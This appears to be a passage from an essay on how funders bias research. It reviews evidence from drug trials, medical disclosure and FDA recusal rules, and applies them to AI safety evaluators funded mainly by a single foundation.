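The dose and the choice of patients can also affect a trial's result. Giving patients too little of a competing drug makes it look weak, and giving them too much makes its side effects look worse. Oostrom describes a dispute over St John's wort, a herbal remedy. In 1996, researchers without company funding combined earlier trials and concluded that it helped people with mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then funded a trial whose researchers found that the herb did not work for major depression. They complained that the earlier work had used inadequate doses of antidepressants, and their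 critics complained that the patients in the Pfizer trial were too ill. Both findings could be right, because they concern different patients.

Researchers also choose what to measure. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* covers 192 trials of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. All but three reported only surrogate outcomes, measurements such as cholesterol levels that stand in for what patients care about, such as avoiding a heart attack. Researchers can also measure many things and emphasise whichever turned out well. If a drug does nothing and a trial measures ten unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% test of statistical significance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

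A sponsor can then decide which trials to publish. Suppose a company runs four trials of a useless drug, with 100 patients in each group, the average in Oostrom's sample. If about half the patients get better anyway, the best of the four trials will show a benefit of about 7 percentage points on average, by chance. If the company publishes only that trial, doctors will see a well-run study in which a useless drug seems to help.

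Selective publication seems to explain much of Oostrom's result. In her data, a good result made publication more likely, and this link was much stronger for drugs whose manufacturer was involved. She found results for only 23% of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. She estimates that including the missing trials would shrink the sponsorship effect by 50% to 90%, depending on how many there are. She considers these estimates rough because nobody knows what most of the missing trials found.

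The effect also fell after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials before enrolling patients. Registration makes it harder to hide a trial, but other transparency rules came in around the same time, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

By contrast, the doses, trial lengths and patients that Oostrom could observe explained only about 4% of the effect, although the margin of error was wide. This doesn't rule out a larger role for trial design in general. She compared trials of the same drugs, which excludes any advantage a company gains by choosing a weak competitor. She also suggests that in psychiatry it may be hard to know in advance which patients would make a drug look good.

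The last stage at which funding can affect a study is the wording of its conclusions. Lundh and colleagues found that conclusions matched results less often in company-sponsored studies (risk ratio 0.83). A reader who skips to the conclusions may therefore get a more favorable picture than the data support.

People who test AI models make similar choices about which dangers to test for, which older model to use as a comparison, how many attempts to allow and which results to publish. The number of attempts, like the dose of a drug, can change the result. If a model has a 2% chance of completing a dangerous task on each independent attempt, it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty. Two evaluators, one allowing a single attempt and the other allowing fifty, could both report honestly and leave readers with opposite impressions.

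### Why checks of study quality miss the problem

Reviewers usually judge trials with standard checklists, checking whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, concealed the assignments from the people enrolling patients, kept track of every patient and reported the outcomes they had planned to report. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between company-sponsored and other studies on these points, but the company-sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment.

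These checks mainly assess whether a trial tested its own question fairly. The one published trial of the useless drug would pass, because the problem is that three other trials went unpublished. A noninferiority trial whose result was largely predictable would also pass. Bero and Grundy also argue that a study with good methods can still favour its sponsor through the framing of its question, its conduct or incomplete reporting.

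Checklists can catch some of this if reviewers can compare the published article with the original plan. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, recommends that authors disclose conflicts of interest partly to help readers judge whether the comparison treatment and the choice of patients were appropriate. But readers of one article can't assess trials they don't know about.

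A good technical review of each report therefore isn't enough for an evaluator with one main donor. The reviewer would also need to know which tests the evaluator considered and rejected, and which it ran but did not publish.

### Is the association a sign of bias?

Oostrom's results partly support the innocent explanation. Companies tend to fund trials of more effective drugs, so a simple comparison of company trials with other trials exaggerates the bias. But companies also choose weaker competitors, and the 49% effect remained when she held both drugs constant. The innocent explanation is harder to rule out in Ahn and colleagues' study. A good researcher may prefer to advise companies with promising drugs, and a survey of trials at one point in time can't separate that from bias.

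Lisa Rosenbaum, a cardiologist and national correspondent for the *New England Journal of Medicine*, took the objection further in three essays there in 2015. She argued that a few notorious scandals had shaped conflict-of-interest rules, and that people react to industry money with moral suspicion before they look at the evidence. Companies and academic doctors develop useful treatments together, and she thought the critics gave too little weight to what patients lose when rules or stigma discourage this work or exclude knowledgeable people.

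Robert Steinbrook, Jerome Kassirer and Marcia Angell, three former senior editors of the journal, replied in the BMJ the same year. They pointed out that judges are supposed to withdraw from cases in which they have a financial stake, and that journalists should not cover companies they have money in. They argued that doctors and the public rely on medical journals for independent advice, and that journals should hold their authors to a similar standard.

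Their argument is strongest for review articles and editorials, which depend mostly on the author's judgment and which someone else can usually write. Barnes and Bero's tobacco reviews show how badly that judgment can go wrong. But the comparison with judges assumes that another judge is available. Rosenbaum's worry about losing expertise is stronger in a field where only a few groups can do the work and most have the same funder.

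Both sides' arguments can hold even if most researchers with conflicts of interest are honest. If a company publishes only its best trials, for example, the researchers who ran them may have done nothing wrong, and telling them to be more honest would not help.

### What philanthropic money changes

Foundations influence which questions researchers study, since that is much of the purpose of a grant. In a 2009 article in *The Lancet*, David McCoy and colleagues examined the Gates Foundation's global health grants from 1998 to 2007, worth $8.95 billion. Twenty organisations received 65% of the money. Just over a third of the total went to basic science or to research and development, mainly for vaccines and microbicides (products meant to prevent sexually transmitted infections).

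A foundation may make good choices about what to fund, and vaccines have saved a great many lives. But other questions may go unstudied, especially when researchers choose topics that attract funding. This was part of Arata Kochi's complaint about malaria research.

Research on companies gives some idea of how funders can shift a whole field. Medical Xpress' *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) summarises a review by Fabbri and colleagues of 36 articles on the subject. Nineteen found that industry tends to favour research on things it can sell. Medical companies fund work on drugs and devices, and food companies study single nutrients rather than whole diets. Seven used internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries. These showed that companies promoted research that supported their policy positions or protected them from lawsuits,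 and spread their priorities through conferences and committees.

The other ten articles reported researchers' own experiences. Opinions about industry's role were mixed and tended to differ between researchers who accepted industry money and those who didn't. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on* notes that studies disagree about whether commercial ties have skewed academic research, and that surveys and interviews can miss influences that researchers overlook.

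A foundation with no product to sell can still have a favourite theory or method. Such preferences matter more when one donor dominates. If a small foundation refuses to fund a question, researchers can try somewhere else. In AI safety, where most philanthropic funding comes from Coefficient Giving, a question that its staff think unimportant may have few other sources of money.

There is much less evidence on whether foundations influence findings. The large medical studies can't settle the question because they compare company-funded research with all other research. Foundation-funded work generally falls in the second group, so these studies would treat any lean towards the funder's views as part of the neutral baseline. Oostrom's data can't settle it either. Only 54 of her trials had no manufacturer behind any of the drugs. Government agencies funded 20 of these, and 32 listed no government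 or industry funding and had a lead author at a university or hospital.

Ahn and colleagues cite a survey that covers funders of all kinds. Of 3,247 health scientists who took part in 2002, 15.5% admitted to changing a study's design, methods or results under pressure from a funding source. This suggests the problem isn't rare, but the figure doesn't separate companies from foundations or governments, and some of the changes may have been improvements.

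Funders without a product to sell can also have a preferred answer. Governments, for example, have policies to defend. ESWI's *How governments influence public health research* introduces a review of such cases and warns that government involvement can draw research away from normal academic practice.

Having more than one funder might reduce a sponsor's influence on findings. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of trials with only industry funding favoured the sponsor's treatment, compared with a still high 80% of trials that combined industry money with other sources. But companies may share costs mainly when they are less sure of success, which could explain the gap, and heavily cited trials are an unusual sample.

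A donor with shares in an AI company is the kind most like the sponsors in the medical studies, although its stake is less direct than a manufacturer's. Those studies give good reason to expect some bias in the company's favour, but the 49% figure can't be applied here because the field and the kind of tie are different. For a donor with strong beliefs but no shares, the medical studies provide little more than an analogy.

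Researchers could test this by adapting Oostrom's method: collecting reports on the same AI model from evaluators with different funders and checking whether the findings tended to favor each funder's financial interests or known views. The evaluators would need similar access to the model, and the researchers would need to see both published and unpublished results and include enough evaluators with unrelated funders. Oostrom could measure Wyeth's influence on the Effexor trials only because someone else had paid for some of them.

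## What must medical researchers disclose, and does it help?

Oostrom could sort drug trials by sponsor partly because their authors had declared who paid them. American medical researchers may have to disclose such payments under four systems: a federal rule for government-funded research, a form that many medical journals share, a rule for trials that support an application to sell a drug, and a public database of company payments. Only the journals' form reliably covers a foundation's grant to a researcher's employer.

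### One researcher under the federal rule

Suppose a cardiologist at an American university applies for a grant to test a blood-pressure drug from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. Her university must then follow Subpart F, a regulation covering institutions that seek or receive research grants from the Public Health Service, which includes NIH. By the time she applies, she must tell a university official about her "significant financial interests" and those of her husband and dependent children. These include any that seem related to her work for the university, not just this trial.

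The Code of Federal Regulations' *Promoting Objectivity in Research* (2018) sets the disclosure threshold at $5,000. For a publicly traded company, a researcher adds what it paid her in the past twelve months to the current value of her shares in it. If a drug's maker paid her $3,000 for consulting and she owns $2,500 of its stock, the total is $5,500 and she must disclose both, although neither alone would exceed the threshold.

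For an unlisted company, the $5,000 threshold applies only to payments, and a researcher must disclose any shares. If her husband has stock options in a startup that makes blood-pressure monitors, she must disclose them even if nobody knows what they are worth. She must also disclose patents that earn her income, unless she has assigned them to the university, and most travel that outsiders pay for.

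A researcher can leave her university salary out of her disclosures, along with any mutual funds whose investments she doesn't control. She can also omit fees for lectures and advisory work from government agencies, American universities and teaching hospitals. Fees from foreign universities and governments aren't exempt, according to NIH's *Financial Conflict of Interest*.

The disclosure threshold was $10,000 until the US health department (HHS) revised the rule in 2011. Some commenters wanted to keep $10,000, and many wanted $100 or zero. HHS chose $5,000 to balance limiting paperwork with protecting objectivity, and noted in the Federal Register (2011) that smaller amounts can still create a conflict.

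The cardiologist's university appoints an official to decide whether she has a conflict of interest. Before 2011, researchers disclosed only the interests that they themselves considered related to the research. HHS worried that a doctor on a drug company's board, for example, might think of the role as clinical work and not mention the income. Under the June 2026 text of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibilities of Institutions regarding Investigator financial conflicts of interest*, an interest is a conflict only if the official decides that the research could affect the interest, or the finances of the company it is in, and that the interest could "directly and significantly" affect the design, conduct or reporting of the research.

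Having an official decide is better than leaving the decision to the cardiologist, but the official works for the university that wants the grant. NIH can ask for the records of any disclosure, including those the official judged harmless.

If the official finds a conflict, the university must have a management plan before it spends any of the grant. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) gives examples of what a plan might require:

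- disclosure of the conflict in publications and talks, or directly to the patients in the trial;
- an independent monitor with the power to protect the research from bias;
- a change to the research plan, or to who does which part of the work;
- sale of the shares, or an end to the relationship with the company.

The cardiologist's plan might require her to sell her stock, tell patients about the consulting fees and let a colleague without ties to the company analyse the results. The university must send NIH a report that gives the value of her financial interest, why it considers that interest a conflict and the main elements of the plan. These include her role in the project, how the plan protects objectivity, her agreement to it and how the university will check that she complies. It updates the report every year.

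A researcher who acquires a new interest during a trial has 30 days to disclose it, and her university has 60 days to review it. If she hid an interest that turns out to be a conflict, the university has 120 days to review the research for bias. If it finds any, it must tell NIH how much harm the bias did and whether the project can be saved.

The public gets much less information than NIH does. When a member of a project's senior staff has a conflict of interest, the university must disclose the researcher's name, title and role, the company, the type of interest and its approximate value. The cardiologist's $5,500 could appear as "$5,000–$9,999". The university can either publish these facts or supply them within five business days to anyone who asks. It doesn't have to publish the management plan, or any interest that the official decided was not a conflict.

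Most disclosures probably fall into that last group. When HHS estimated the cost of the 2011 revision, it assumed that 38,000 researchers had significant financial interests and that institutions would report about 950 conflicts a year. If those figures are right, the public can find out about only one in forty of the researchers who disclose interests. They were planning figures, but HHS based them partly on its experience with the earlier rule.

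### Three other systems

If a company uses the cardiologist's trial to get its drug approved, it must follow a separate rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Financial Disclosure by Clinical Investigators*. The company must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about the financial interests of the researchers who treated or assessed the patients. These include any pay that depended on the trial's outcome, any stake in the product, such as a patent, and large payments or shareholdings. Otherwise, it must certify that there were none, or that it tried diligently to find out and couldn't.

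When she publishes the results, many journals will require her to fill in the disclosure form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). She must list everyone who supported the work, however long ago, and her other relevant relationships from the past 36 months. These can include relationships with makers of other blood-pressure drugs, even if her article never mentions those drugs.

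In the fourth system, Open Payments, manufacturers and distributors of drugs and devices report what they give to physicians, some other clinicians and teaching hospitals, according to CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. CMS's *Law and Policy* says the agency must publish the data by 30 June each year. The records for 2025 total $14.67 billion, of which CMS's *Data Overview* classes $9.5 billion as research payments. Because companies report the payments, anyone can compare the records with what a researcher declared.

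| System | What researchers or companies must disclose | Period | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal research rule (Subpart F) | Pay plus listed shares above $5,000; any unlisted shares | Pay over the past 12 months; current shares | Employer; NIH and the public for conflicts only |
| ICMJE form | Support and relevant relationships of any size | Whole project for support of the work; 36 months for the rest | Journal editors and readers |
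| FDA rule | Sponsor's payments above $25,000; its listed shares above $50,000; any unlisted shares, stake in the product or pay tied to the result | The study and one year afterwards | FDA |
| Open Payments | Payments of $10, or $100 a year in total, under the original law; now higher because of inflation | Each calendar year | Public |

### A foundation's grant to the employer

Suppose a foundation gives the university $2 million for the cardiologist's laboratory, including her salary, and pays her $6,000 personally for advice. Under Subpart F, she must disclose the $6,000 but not the $2 million, because the grant goes to the university, which pays her, and the rule excludes salary from an employer. She could easily do without the fee but might lose her job without the grant.

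HHS recognised that companies can pay researchers through nonprofits. Before 2011, researchers did not have to disclose fees that any nonprofit paid them for lectures or advisory work. HHS ended this exemption for most nonprofits because some, such as foundations that drug companies support, get money from companies with a stake in the research. Some commenters wanted researchers to disclose only fees from nonprofits with mainly corporate funding. HHS refused because it thought researchers would find it hard to identify a nonprofit's funders and university officials would find it easier.

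This is a sensible way to handle ultimate sources, since the researcher reports the fee and someone else traces the money. The tracing could even cover a foundation's investments. If the foundation owned shares in the drug's maker, the trial could affect the foundation's finances, and the official could treat the $6,000 fee as related to the research. But the rule does not require anyone to trace the $2 million grant this way.

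In 2011, HHS also declined to cover payments from individuals, because it expected that a person who pays a researcher would usually be acting for an organisation. That is less likely for a billionaire who funds research personally. HHS considered requiring every institution to have a policy on its own conflicts of interest, but decided that this would cause confusion without guidance on what the policy should contain, and that the guidance needed more work. The university therefore has no duty under Subpart F to report that it depends on the foundation.

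NIH does learn about many foundation grants through a different form, called Other Support. Senior researchers must list their current and proposed projects "from whatever source", even if the money goes through their employer, according to NIH's *Pre-award and Post-award Disclosures Relating to the Biographical Sketch and Other Support* (2022). They don't have to list salary from their own institution or gifts given with nothing expected in return, so a donation with no conditions could go unlisted. Such donations give researchers the most freedom in how they work, but a researcher hoping for another still has a reason to please the donor.

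The FDA rule covers some grants to researchers' employers, but only from the trial's sponsor. If the foundation paid for the trial and also gave the laboratory $100,000 for other research, the drug company would have to report the $100,000. If the drug company sponsored the trial instead, nobody would have to report the foundation's grant, even if the foundation owned shares in the company. Foundation grants don't appear in Open Payments either, because only manufacturers and distributors report to it.

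The journals' form has the widest coverage. An earlier version, ICMJE's *Form for Disclosure of Potential Conflicts of Interest*, included payments to "you or your institution" and named private foundations as a possible source. A later ICMJE proposal also covered payments to the institution. EASE's *Declaration of competing interests*, a template from an association of science editors, follows the ICMJE categories and includes grants "from any entity". The cardiologist would therefore have to name the foundation in her article.

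The disclosure form has no column for the amount, so a $20,000 travel grant can look the same as $2 million that pays for a laboratory. If one foundation funds most of a field, its name will appear on nearly every article. Readers won't learn how much each research group depends on the foundation, when the grants come up for renewal or what the foundation owns. They also rarely find out who reviewed an article, so they can't tell whether the reviewers have the same funder.

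Nobody runs an equivalent of Open Payments for foundations. American private foundations list their grants and investments in public tax returns, so a determined reader could work out some of the same information. Donors who give personally or through a limited liability company don't have to file such returns.

None of the four systems would cover the hypothetical AI evaluator. It takes no money from the Public Health Service, runs no drug trials, receives nothing from drug companies and doesn't publish in medical journals. Even if it adopted Subpart F voluntarily, its staff could truthfully report no significant financial interests, because the 60% of its budget that comes from one foundation reaches them as salary.

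### How disclosure affects people who give and receive advice

Wider disclosure rules would be worth having if disclosure reduced bias or helped people allow for it, but the best-known experiment found the opposite. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked students to guess the value of the coins in several jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. The students earned more for accurate guesses. Other students, acting as advisers, examined the jars closely and suggested a value.

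Advisers who earned more if the guess was accurate suggested $16.48 on average. Those who earned more if the guess was too high suggested an average of $20.16 when guessers were not told about this incentive and $24.16 when they were. Guessers discounted the advice more after disclosure, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so they ended up worse off than without disclosure, and the advisers ended up better off.

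The same researchers looked for an explanation in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). They found evidence that some advisers exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice, and that others feel freer to exaggerate once they have disclosed their conflict of interest. They also found that seeing unbiased advice next to biased advice helped people discount the biased advice more accurately.

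Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives the advice. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments on this. In the basic version, people chose between two prize draws after an adviser had recommended the worse one. If the adviser disclosed that he would gain if they chose it, they trusted the recommendation less but were more likely to follow it. They didn't want to deprive the adviser of the money or seem to be calling him dishonest.

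This pressure fell when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure, when the adviser didn't know that the person being advised had seen it, or when that person could decide in private or change their mind later. A government official who reads an evaluator's report alone therefore probably feels little of it, but one who discusses the findings with the evaluator's director, and needs the evaluator's help next year, may feel more.

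In other experiments, disclosure did not always backfire. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) states its finding in its title. *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure made advice less biased when advisers were thinking about a professional duty to put the client first, but could make it more biased when they were thinking in business terms. Unlike the students with the jars, an evaluator has a profession and a reputation to lose, so I would not expect its staff to exaggerate merely because they had disclosed a grant.

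Disclosure also seems to discourage people from taking on conflicts. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept an incentive that would conflict with their duty. Advisers were more likely to turn it down if they would have to disclose it. This is a good argument for evaluators to disclose consulting fees, gifts and staff shareholdings, which they can refuse, but a weaker one for disclosing the main donor's grant, which they can't refuse without losing most of their budget.

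### Whether readers take disclosures into account

Doctors seem to react to a trial's funding, at least when they read about invented trials. For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim and colleagues invited 503 American specialists in internal medicine to read short summaries of invented drug trials, and 269 took part. The researchers varied how rigorous the trial was and whether the summary said a drug company had funded it, said NIH had funded it, or named no funder.

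The doctors were less willing to prescribe a drug after a company-funded trial than after an NIH-funded one (odds ratio 0.52). If half of them would prescribe the drug after the NIH trial, about 34% would do so after an otherwise identical company trial. They were also more willing to prescribe a drug after a highly rigorous trial than after a moderately rigorous one (odds ratio 3.07), a difference that would raise the share prescribing it from 50% to about 75%.

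The doctors marked down company trials at every level of rigour. Jeffrey Drazen, then editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published the study, objected in an editorial, *Believe the Data*, that doctors should judge a trial by its design and conduct, not by who paid for it. He was right that a blanket discount is unfair to a company that runs an excellent trial. But some discount is reasonable even for a trial that looks rigorous. Lundh and colleagues found that company-sponsored trials favour their sponsors even though they do about as well as others on standard quality checks, and a doctor who sees only a summary can't tell whether the company left other trials unpublished.

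In a later trial, Buffel du Vaure and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned French general practitioners to read real summaries of published trials with no funding information, with the funding source, or with both the funding source and the authors' conflicts of interest. They found "no evidence of a large impact" on the doctors' confidence in the conclusions. Disclosure may have little effect on patients' trust either. When Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021) sent patients at the Cleveland Clinic information about their doctors' payments from industry, the patients learned about the payments but did not trust their doctors any less.

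Peer reviewers ought to be better at using disclosures, since they are experts whose job is to find faults. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) tested this in a randomised trial of 1,480 manuscripts submitted to the journal *Annals of Emergency Medicine* between 2014 and 2018. Some reviewers received the authors' full ICMJE disclosures before they started, and others did not.

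On a five-point scale of overall quality, reviewers who received the disclosures gave an average score of 2.74, compared with 2.70 from reviewers who did not. For manuscripts whose authors had declared a conflict, the averages were 2.96 and 2.85. More skeptical reviewers would have given these manuscripts lower scores, but those who received the disclosures scored them 0.11 points higher. The 95% confidence interval for that difference ran from −0.05 to 0.26, so any reduction in scores due to disclosure was probably very small.

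The reviewers may have ignored the disclosures, or they may have found nothing in them they could use. A list of companies doesn't show how large a payment was or which part of a study it might have affected. Reviewers can also do little about a conflict beyond lowering a score or asking for changes.

The FDA can do much more. Under its rule, staff consider the size and type of an interest, how much it would gain in value if the drug were approved, and whether the trial's design protects against bias. For example, a trial may be protected from the bias of one researcher who owns shares if most of the other researchers have no financial interest, or if someone else measures the outcomes. If staff still have serious doubts, the FDA can audit the data, request a new analysis or an independent study, or refuse to rely on the trial. Nobody seems to have tested experimentally how well this works,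 but it avoids a weakness of the other systems, where the people who receive a disclosure often can't act on it.

### A disclosure for an evaluator with few donors

Suppose the hypothetical evaluator publishes a reassuring report on a new AI model in April 2027. A conventional disclosure would read: "A grant from the Foundation supported this work. The authors declare no competing interests." Both sentences could be true, but a reader would learn almost nothing about the pressure on the evaluator. A more useful version might read:

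> The Foundation is providing $6 million of the evaluator's $10 million budget for 2027 (60%). The current grant ends on 30 June 2027, and the Foundation will decide in May whether to renew it. At the end of 2026, the Foundation owned $300 million of shares in the company that developed this model, or 15% of the Foundation's assets. The company paid the evaluator nothing, and none of the evaluator's staff own shares in the company. Two outside experts reviewed this report. The Foundation funds one reviewer's employer, and the other reviewer has no financial tie to the Foundation or the company.

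The share of the budget matters more than the amount, because an evaluator with $100 million a year could lose $6 million without much trouble. The renewal date shows how soon the evaluator might lose funding over an unwelcome finding. Here the foundation will decide a month after the report comes out. If it had renewed the grant in January for three years, with no right to cancel, the same 60% would be much less worrying.

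The shareholding shows which result would benefit the foundation. If a critical report made the company's shares fall by 5%, the foundation would lose $15 million, which is two and a half times what it gives the evaluator each year but only 0.75% of its assets. If the shares made up 80% of the foundation's assets, the same fall would reduce those assets by 4%. Readers who knew only the dollar value of the shares couldn't tell which case applied.

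The evaluator may not know what its donors own, so it would need to ask them before accepting a grant. Some donors would refuse to answer, and others might fund a group that doesn't ask. Reporting each stake as "under 1%", "1% to 10%" or "over 10%" of the donor's assets would protect some privacy and still give readers most of what they need. Stakes in unlisted companies are harder to value, but the evaluator could at least report that they exist.

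The evaluator also needs a threshold for listing donors, or readers will have to search through hundreds of small gifts. It could list every donor who gives at least 5% of its budget, which here means $500,000. Donors with a stake in a company it tests need a lower threshold, because even a modest gift from them can look like an attempt to buy goodwill. Subpart F sets a precedent by requiring researchers to disclose any shares in an unlisted company but only larger holdings in a listed one. The evaluator could likewise list every gift from donors with a stake in a company it tests.

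The disclosure should appear in the report itself, where readers decide whether to believe the findings. A page of annual totals elsewhere on a website is less useful, and an announcement weeks later, like Epoch AI's disclosure of OpenAI's role in FrontierMath, reaches people who have already made up their minds. Donors could publish the same facts about their grants, although Coefficient Giving has ended its routine disclosures. Readers could then check one account against the other, as they can with Open Payments. They would also get the information from someone other than the evaluator, which reduced the pressure on people in Sah and colleagues' experiments.

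Even complete disclosure is of limited use if every available expert would have to disclose the same conflict. The foundation funds four of the five other groups that could check the hypothetical evaluator's work. A register of every group's main donors would let a reader find the fifth and ask for its opinion. Comparing the two opinions would resemble the remedy that worked for Cain and colleagues, who showed people biased and unbiased advice together. If the fifth group has no time or can't access the model, the reader will know about the conflict but have nobody independent to ask.

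## Who should step aside when most experts share a funder?

When an expert discloses a conflict of interest, readers still have to judge how far to trust that expert. Recusal avoids this by keeping the expert out of the decision. Medical panels have long relied on recusal, which works if someone without the conflict can replace the expert. When one donor funds most of a field, the replacement will usually have the same conflict.

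### How the FDA decides who can serve

The FDA asks committees of outside experts for advice on drugs. Most members serve as temporary government employees, so 18 U.S.C. § 208 bars them from working on a matter that could affect their own finances. The ban also applies if the matter could affect the finances of a member's spouse, minor children, business partners or employer, of any organisation the member helps to run, or of anyone the member is negotiating a job with.

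Guidance from FDA (2008) breaks the decision into steps. Suppose the FDA wants the cardiologist from the blood-pressure example on a committee reviewing a new drug, and she has an ongoing consulting contract with its maker. Staff first ask whether the meeting concerns particular companies or products. If it dealt only with a broad subject such as statistical methods, she could take part no matter what she owned. Staff then list every company the decision could affect, including makers of competing drugs, and she reports her current interests in them. A contract that ended last month would not disqualify her, though it might raise concerns about appearances.

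Next, staff ask whether the decision would have a "direct and predictable effect" on those interests, ignoring exempt ones such as diversified mutual funds. The FDA won't consider an exception for some interests, such as leading her university's trial of the drug when the maker funds it. Otherwise, it adds up what she, her husband and her young children have at stake, and she ordinarily can't take part if the total is above $50,000. A five-year consulting contract worth $100,000 counts as $20,000.

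Below that limit, the FDA can grant a waiver. Under *18 U.S.C. § 208 Acts Affecting a Personal Financial Interest*, the official who appoints her must certify in writing that the need for her services "outweighs the potential for a conflict of interest". The waiver can let her vote or only speak. Until 2012, the FDA also had to show that the committee needed her "essential expertise", and in its 2008 guidance it told staff in most cases to document a search for someone equally qualified with fewer conflicts. Congress then removed the essential-expertise test, according to FDA's *Public Availability of Advisory Committee Members' Financial Interest Information and Waivers* (2014). The FDA must still publish each waiver, with its reasons and the type and approximate size of the interest, normally at least 15 days before the meeting.

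The statute counts an employer's interests, so a drug company's grant to the cardiologist's university can disqualify her even if she gets nothing personally. But suppose a foundation funds her laboratory and owns shares in the drug's maker. The foundation isn't her employer, so the law doesn't treat its shares as hers. Her university wants to keep the funding, but a vote against the drug would threaten that funding only if the foundation chose to retaliate. The guidance excludes effects that depend on speculative events, so she could probably vote without a waiver.

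The FDA has a weaker category, the "appearance issue", for ties that might lead a reasonable person to doubt a member's impartiality. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the agency can let the member take part if the government's interest in having them outweighs that doubt. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined one common source of such ties, the advocacy groups that many patient and consumer representatives on FDA drug committees help to run. At 38% of 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022, at least one of these representatives was active in a group that took money from drug companies. At 11% of the meetings, the group took money from the company whose drug was under review.

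The closest medical parallel to an evaluator with a conflicted donor is a tie where the money goes to an organisation and the person who votes may never receive any of it. The FDA is much less open about how it handles these ties. Kanter and Mankowitz report that it issues waivers for appearance issues at 27% of meetings and has never posted one. The section of the disclosure form that covers such ties, "Other Involvements", takes up about 2% of the form.

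### Excluding people from the room, the vote or the chair

Groups that write medical guidelines and reviews often limit how many conflicted members they can have. In 2011, the Institute of Medicine recommended that guideline groups choose members without conflicts where possible, keep conflicted members in the minority, and appoint a chair who has no conflicts. It also wanted members to sell their investments in affected companies and leave those companies' advisory boards. But it accepted that some groups can't do their work without conflicted specialists.

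Under the 2015 principles of the Guidelines International Network, an association of organisations that write guidelines, nobody with a direct financial conflict should help decide which way a recommendation goes or how strong it is. Conflicted experts may still discuss particular topics if the organisers invite a balance of opinion. The chair should have no conflict, and if that is impossible, a co-chair without one should lead the group.

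Cochrane, whose reviews combine the results of many studies, used to require that a majority of a review's authors have no relevant financial conflicts. In 2020, it raised the required share to two-thirds. The lead author must also have no such conflicts.

A conflicted chair faces stricter rules than other conflicted members because the chair can set the agenda and decide when the discussion is over. Taking away an expert's vote removes less influence than it seems to. The FDA has said that a member's main impact is "his or her contribution to the discussion", as Kanter and Mankowitz note. An expert who gives evidence, answers questions and leaves before the panel deliberates has less influence than one who stays to argue without voting.

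### Would recusal have changed the FDA's votes?

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 meetings of FDA drug committees from 2001 to 2004 and found that members rarely stepped aside. Members or voting consultants declared conflicts at 73% of the meetings, but members stepped aside in only 22 cases, about 1% of all attendances by members.

At 76 of the meetings, the committee held a yes-or-no vote on a particular product. Lurie and colleagues recounted these votes without the conflicted participants. Removing everyone with any conflict never changed the result, but it made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at 8 and no different at 4.

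Participants with a conflict were 1.10 times as likely as others at the same meeting to vote for the drug. If 60 of 100 people without conflicts would vote for it, 66 of 100 with conflicts would. A difference that small rarely changes a decision, and 34 of the 76 votes were unanimous.

The recount removed conflicted members' votes but not the influence of what they had said before voting. If they had swayed the other members, panels with more conflicted members should have voted more favorably on drugs overall. Lurie and colleagues looked for this relationship and found none, though they had few meetings to analyze.

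Even so, conflicted members can decide a close vote. In 2005, a year the study did not cover, an FDA panel considered the risks of three COX-2 painkillers. Advisers who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for advisers without conflicts. If the conflicted advisers had stepped aside, the panel would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

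### One paymaster or several

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Pham-Kanter could therefore separate members with ties only to the sponsor (the company seeking approval) from members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors.

Members with ties only to the sponsor were more likely than members without ties to vote for its drug (odds ratio 1.49), and the odds ratio was 4.97 for those who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone. The New York Times' *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) puts the chance of voting for the sponsor at 52% for members overall, 63% for those with ties only to the sponsor, and 84% for those on an advisory board for it alone. For members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors,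 the odds ratio was only 1.16, too close to 1 to distinguish from chance.

If experts respond to incentives, someone paid only by a drug's maker has more reason to vote for the drug than someone also paid by the maker's rivals. The first expert can please their only client by voting for the drug. The second will disappoint a client whichever way they vote, but would still have income if that client dropped them. An evaluator with a single donor is like the first expert, and an evaluator whose donors want different things is closer to the second.

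The comparison is suggestive at best. Pham-Kanter did not assign the ties at random. Companies may choose their friends for their advisory boards, while several rivals want to hire the most eminent specialists. The gap between 1.16 and 1.49 is also modest.

Rivalry between clients seems to have protected members who had several. Grants from three foundations that own shares in the same AI company would be more like three payments from one sponsor. Rivals also share some interests. An expert with grants from shareholders of both Anthropic and OpenAI has little reason to prefer one company's model, but might be reluctant to support a rule that would delay both companies' releases. Lurie and colleagues found a hint of this. People with ties to a competitor were 1.20 times as likely as others to vote for the drug under review, against the competitor's apparent interest. One explanation they offer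 is that people with any industry ties tend to be friendlier to industry in general.

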